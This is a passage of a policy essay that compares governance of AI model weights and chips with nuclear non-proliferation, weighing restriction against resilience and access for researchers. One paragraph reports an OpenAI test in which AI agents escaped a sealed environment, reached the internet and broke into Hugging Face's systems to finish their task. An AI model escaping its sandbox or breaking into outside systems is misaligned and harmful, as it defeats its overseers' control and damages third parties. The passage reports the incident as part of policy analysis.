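Resilience, by contrast, consists of many separate measures. Governments could pay people who report software flaws in hospitals and schools, as technology companies already do for their own products. They could fund staged attacks on power grids to find weaknesses. In biology, companies that make DNA to order could screen requests more carefully, and governments could track dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they do not require anyone to restrict a model.

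Encryption software, whose history Kapoor and Narayanan recount, is a closer parallel to model weights than uranium is because, like weights, it is a file that anyone can copy. The US government once restricted encryption software through export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and policy changes eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects its users, while some models can also write working attacks, so the successful release of encryption does not show that releasing weights would turn out as well.

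Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck is too broad. A developer still needs thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model, and they themselves describe export controls on chips as a modest measure. The claim is stronger for models whose weights are already public.

They also concede that restricting the most advanced models might help in the short run, and that the US government has so far done little to build resilience. Building it requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money for years, whereas an order to an AI company is much quicker. The export order of June 2026 came in a private letter, the kind of shortcut around normal lawmaking that they warn against.

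### Doubts about the analogy itself

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (September 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons questioned whether nuclear weapons are a good guide to AI. She wrote that American nuclear policy aims at "surety", which means keeping the weapons safe, secure and under government control at all times, whereas AI companies make money by getting their models to as many people as possible. She acknowledged modest exceptions, such as the limited first release of Mythos 5.

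Gibbons also compared who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide to release a model that might later harm millions. But voters choose the president and Congress can remove a president from office, while company heads answer to investors.

Unlike plutonium, an AI model can escape custody without anyone stealing it, so developers have to guard against the model's own actions as well as theft. Gibbons describes an OpenAI test in which AI agents, confined to a sealed online space, found a weakness, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to complete their task.

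An essay in *Foreign Affairs* the same month, which Minval published in Russian, argued that the nuclear record is less encouraging than its admirers think. Inspections and treaties are only part of the reason that just nine countries have the bomb. American pressure stopped some programmes, Israeli air strikes destroyed others, and several governments gave up because of the cost or a change in domestic politics. Determined countries, such as India and North Korea, built the bomb anyway. If AI controls need the same kind of pressure, treaties and inspections will not be enough.

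Gibbons quotes another line from the essay, that "the world of nuclear weapons holds no comparable analog to the public release" of such a powerful and adaptable technology. No government has ever made a working nuclear weapon available for anyone to copy and improve, but developers do something similar whenever they publish a capable model's weights.

The critics disagree about how much to control AI. Gibbons thinks AI is harder to secure than a bomb and concludes that it needs binding rules and perhaps delayed releases, while Kapoor and Narayanan infer from the same difficulty that restrictions will fail. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, want countries to regulate AI at home before they attempt international frameworks. Hatz partly defends the comparison, arguing that it can be useful even where it fails. If uranium inspections worked because uranium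 is scarce and measurable, people designing AI rules can look for something else with those properties.

### Comparing the technologies point by point

The two technologies differ in ways that favour different policies.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI models | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, above all for training | Restricting chips |
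| Cost of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Almost nothing for anyone with the weights | Restricting finished models before release |
| Detectability | Large plants, and material that inspectors can measure | Large data centres are visible, but copied weights are not | Restricting chips |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies that sell access | Restricting finished models to a service |
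| Civilian value | Reactors are useful, but bombs have almost no civilian use | The same model does ordinary and dangerous work | Releasing widely |
| Defensive use | A bomb can deter an attack but not block one | A model can find and repair flaws | Releasing widely, after a head start for defenders |
| Fall of the barrier | Slow, over decades | Fast, often within months | Restricting know-how, if anyone can keep it secret |

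Chips are a scarce input, but they are more like a uranium-enrichment plant than like uranium. Uranium goes into the bomb, so counting it gives an upper limit on the number of bombs. Chips stay in the data centre after training, and their owner can use them to train another model. Running the finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains a leading model, but they do much less to limit who uses one after its weights are public.

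The amount to control also changes for AI, whereas the IAEA can watch for a fixed quantity of plutonium because the physics of a bomb stays the same. The computing cost of matching GPT-3 fell by more than 85% in two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $15 million to match in two years and little more than $2 million in four. A government with a fixed threshold would miss the later copies, but repeatedly lowering the threshold to catch them would eventually require inspecting ordinary businesses and universities.

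Better chips and better methods both contribute to that fall, and export controls can restrict only the chips. The best argument for secrecy about know-how is that the cost would fall more slowly for everyone else if developers kept their most efficient training methods private. But methods are hard to keep secret. In one study that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord examined how Soviet spies got into the wartime bomb project and concluded that key ideas in AI would leak even under similar security. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe warned that secrecy can damage an organisation's own decisions and the trust that countries need to cooperate.

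Inspectors can find a large data centre in satellite images, but they can't tell from the images whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. The consultants of 1946 faced the same problem with nuclear plants that had both peaceful and military uses. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code inside the data centre and report only whether the owner was following the rules, so that no human inspector would see trade secrets. They admit the idea is speculative.

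Private ownership can make restriction easier, because a company can earn money from a controlled service without publishing the weights. Much of the pressure to publish them comes instead from customers who want control over their own systems and from developers trying to catch up with the leaders.

Civilian value is the strongest reason for wide release. The non-proliferation treaty could offer countries reactors in return for giving up bombs because reactors and bombs are different machines. A developer cannot as easily separate a model's useful programming skill from its ability to attack software.

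The value of defensive use depends on the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that computer network defenders have an advantage over attackers because they have fuller access to the system and can test it more thoroughly. Defenders gain less in biology, where a vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software update.

### The best reply from each side

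Supporters of restriction can answer that an imperfect barrier may still be worth having. The nuclear system did not stop every country, but few people think it was useless. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI from people who might use it for mass murder, not from China. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, even one extra year without it would give governments time to screen DNA orders and stockpile treatments. The resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan want can't protect anyone until they are in place, and the two say governments have been slow to pay for them.

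Supporters of resilience can answer that nuclear controls and restrictions on AI models fail differently. When nuclear controls fail, one more government gets a bomb after years of expensive work, and other countries often see it coming. A leaked model can spread around the world within days. Restriction gives no protection after that, but repairs to computer systems still protect them whichever model an attacker uses.

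Each reply is stronger for one danger than for the other. In cybersecurity, open-weight models catch up within months, so a restriction is best used as a short head start, which is close to Toner's adaptation buffer. Defences in biology are slower, which strengthens the case for never publishing the weights of the most dangerous models, provided tests show that these models would help an amateur overcome the practical difficulties as well as the gaps in knowledge.

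### What follows for researchers

Nuclear controls worked better on material than on knowledge, and computing power is the part of AI most like material. A university can lend a researcher 100 chips for a month, measure their use, and take them back. Weights are more like information. A laboratory can weigh plutonium when a borrower returns it, but nobody can prove that a borrower has deleted every copy of a file. A developer that would not accept a model's publication should therefore let researchers use the model on the developer's own computers instead of sending them the weights.

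The nuclear comparison gives little reason to keep most methods secret. A paper on how to test a model for hidden abilities, for example, does not give its readers a dangerous model or the chips to train one. A paper on making training far cheaper is a harder case, because it lowers the barrier that chip controls depend on.

Controls on chips would also affect researchers unequally. A threshold that caught only the largest training runs would spare volunteer projects like EleutherAI's and nearly all academic work. But if a treaty barred whole countries from buying powerful chips, as Belfield's proposal could, researchers there might be unable to run even a published model at full size. Hatz notes that critics have long accused the nuclear system of dividing the world in this way.

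A fairer arrangement would offer something in return, as the non-proliferation treaty did. Hatz describes one such plan, "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate their own developers, share AI's benefits widely and jointly restrict chip sales to countries that stayed out. The Norwegian and Finnish appeal also calls for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted ways of testing models, according to Hindustan Times.

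Stricter containment could make outside research harder for a time. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they wrote that developers should at first keep the most advanced models disconnected from all outside networks. Independent researchers could not then use such a model over the internet and would have to travel to the developer's site or wait until the developer connected it.
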